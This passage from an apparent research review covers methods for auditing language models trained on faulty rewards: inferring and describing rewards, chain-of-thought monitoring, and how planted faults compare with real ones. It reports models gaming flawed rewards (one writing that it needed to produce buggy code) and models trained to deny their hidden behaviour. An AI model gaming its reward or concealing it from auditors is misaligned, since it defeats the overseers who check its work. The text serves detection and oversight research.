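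To describe the reward, Yan and Hewitt sample answers to 50 prompts every ten training steps and record their scores. They choose the five prompts whose answers differ most in reward and show these answers, with their scores, to GPT-5.6 Terra, which proposes eight descriptions. They then add each description to the prompt of an untrained model and keep the one that raises the model's reward the most. This selects a description by its effect on the actual reward rather than by how plausible it sounds.

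The winning descriptions were close to the truth for all three faulty rewards. One was that the reward favoured Gemini's answer whatever its quality. Yan and Hewitt supplied no labelled hacks, and told the language model only the stated intent and that the reward might not match that intent. In that sense, the method found hacks that nobody had described to it.

It could do so because it had much more information than a method that uses only the finished model. In the early-stopping example, the log ratio ranked the best answer too low because that answer was rare. A record of scored outputs shows the answer's high reward the first time the model writes it. The scores also come directly from the reward, so changes from other stages of training do not affect them. Neither the log ratio nor the record shows the reward of an answer that the model never writes during training.

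All three rewards also worked directly against the stated intent, which made the contrast between high-scoring and low-scoring answers unusually clear. A reward that was mostly right but slightly favoured long answers would leave a weaker pattern in examples from five prompts.

The method also made mistakes on correct rewards. In the coding task, the correct reward checked only whether a program passed ten tests. According to one description, it favoured code resembling a reference solution and might reject valid alternatives. According to another, it might reject unconventional solutions. These descriptions could lead an auditor to report a fault that did not exist.

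Accurate descriptions can mislead too. In the judging task, Yan and Hewitt chose pairs of answers that people liked equally, so the correct reward favoured a tie. The method described this reward as favouring ties regardless of quality. A reader who didn't know how Yan and Hewitt chose the pairs would mistake this for a fault.

### What the descriptions did for monitoring

Yan and Hewitt then retrained each model from the start. They put the description in the prompt for half of the sampled answers, but updated the model as if the prompt had not contained it. This teaches the model to mention the reward in its reasoning even when the prompt does not. Some models then wrote that they needed to produce buggy code.

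They report two scores for the monitor, both from 0 to 1. The first measures how well the monitor can tell that a particular output is a hack, and the second measures how well it can tell which reward the model was trained on. Each score multiplies the share of cases the monitor catches by a measure of how rarely it raises false alarms. For the second score, a monitor that flags 80% of outputs from wrongly rewarded models and clears 75% of outputs from correctly rewarded ones gets 0.60. The first score rose from 0.13 to 0.37 on average, and the second rose from 0.17 to 0.59.

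Nearly all of the improvement came from catching more hacks, 85% instead of 18%. False alarms also increased, especially in the judging task, where the monitor flagged mentions of exact ties as signs of a bad reward. The gains varied between models. In the writing task, the first score rose from 0.31 to 0.91 for the smallest model, gpt-oss-20b, but fell from 0.23 to 0.17 for gpt-oss-120b, which hacked less than half as often after the new training.

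An outside auditor has no training scores, but could try the same procedure with inferred ones. They would score answers from the base and trained models with a network like the one in IR³, then ask a language model what separates the highest-scoring answers from the lowest. This would remove the need for labelled hacks. However, the language model's description would cover everything that changed in training, and the final check would only show whether the described behaviour raised the inferred reward. Neither Yan and Hewitt nor Beigi and colleagues tested this combination.

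### From planted faults to real ones

Success on planted faults does not reliably predict success on a real model. Sheshadri and colleagues point out that narrow fine-tuning changes a small and fairly readable part of a network, so their models may be easier to audit than one whose faults developed over long training. In other ways planted faults are harder to find, because researchers trained these models to deny what they were doing, whereas a model that pads its answers does so openly.

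Two findings in this literature concern faults that nobody planted. In one, Anthropic used an agent to hold hundreds of probing conversations in parallel with Claude Opus 4 before its release. The agent surfaced several behaviours that Anthropic later described in its safety assessment, including a tendency the company calls the "spiritual bliss" attractor state. It found them by talking to the model, without inferring a reward, and people had to review the many transcripts of possible concern that it produced.

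The other finding comes from Wu and Che, who applied their panel method to the released Qwen2.5. On political prompts, the features that the panel could not account for concerned emergency powers, the suspension of media during unrest, and arguments that put public order above individual rights. Suppressing these features lowered Qwen's refusal rate on one set of political prompts from 100% to 64% and did not affect its answers on mathematics, code, recipes and weather. Wu and Che present the result only as a difference between Qwen and the panel's four models. It is not evidence of a reward hack, because the difference could come from pretraining, or Qwen's developers could have intended it.

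Neither case is a reward hack that reward inference uncovered in a deployed model. A developer who suspects a specific hack could confirm it quite easily. If an inferred reward suggests that training favoured caveats, the developer can add caveats to some answers and remove them from others, changing nothing else, and score both versions with the training reward. The suspicion is right if the caveats raise the reward and careful reviewers think they make the answers worse. An inferred reward can therefore be useful without being accurate everywhere, as long as it suggests faults that are worth checking, and not so many that the real ones get lost.

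A blind trial could test whether reward inference finds hacks that nobody described. A developer would train several models, some on rewards with a known flaw and some on sound ones, and give auditors each model with its base version but no examples of hacks. One group of auditors would use reward inference, then submit a short ranked list of suspected faults for each model or report none. A second group would submit the same kind of list after only reading pairs of answers from the two versions. If the first group found no more faults than the second, or raised more false alarms, there would be little reason to infer a reward.
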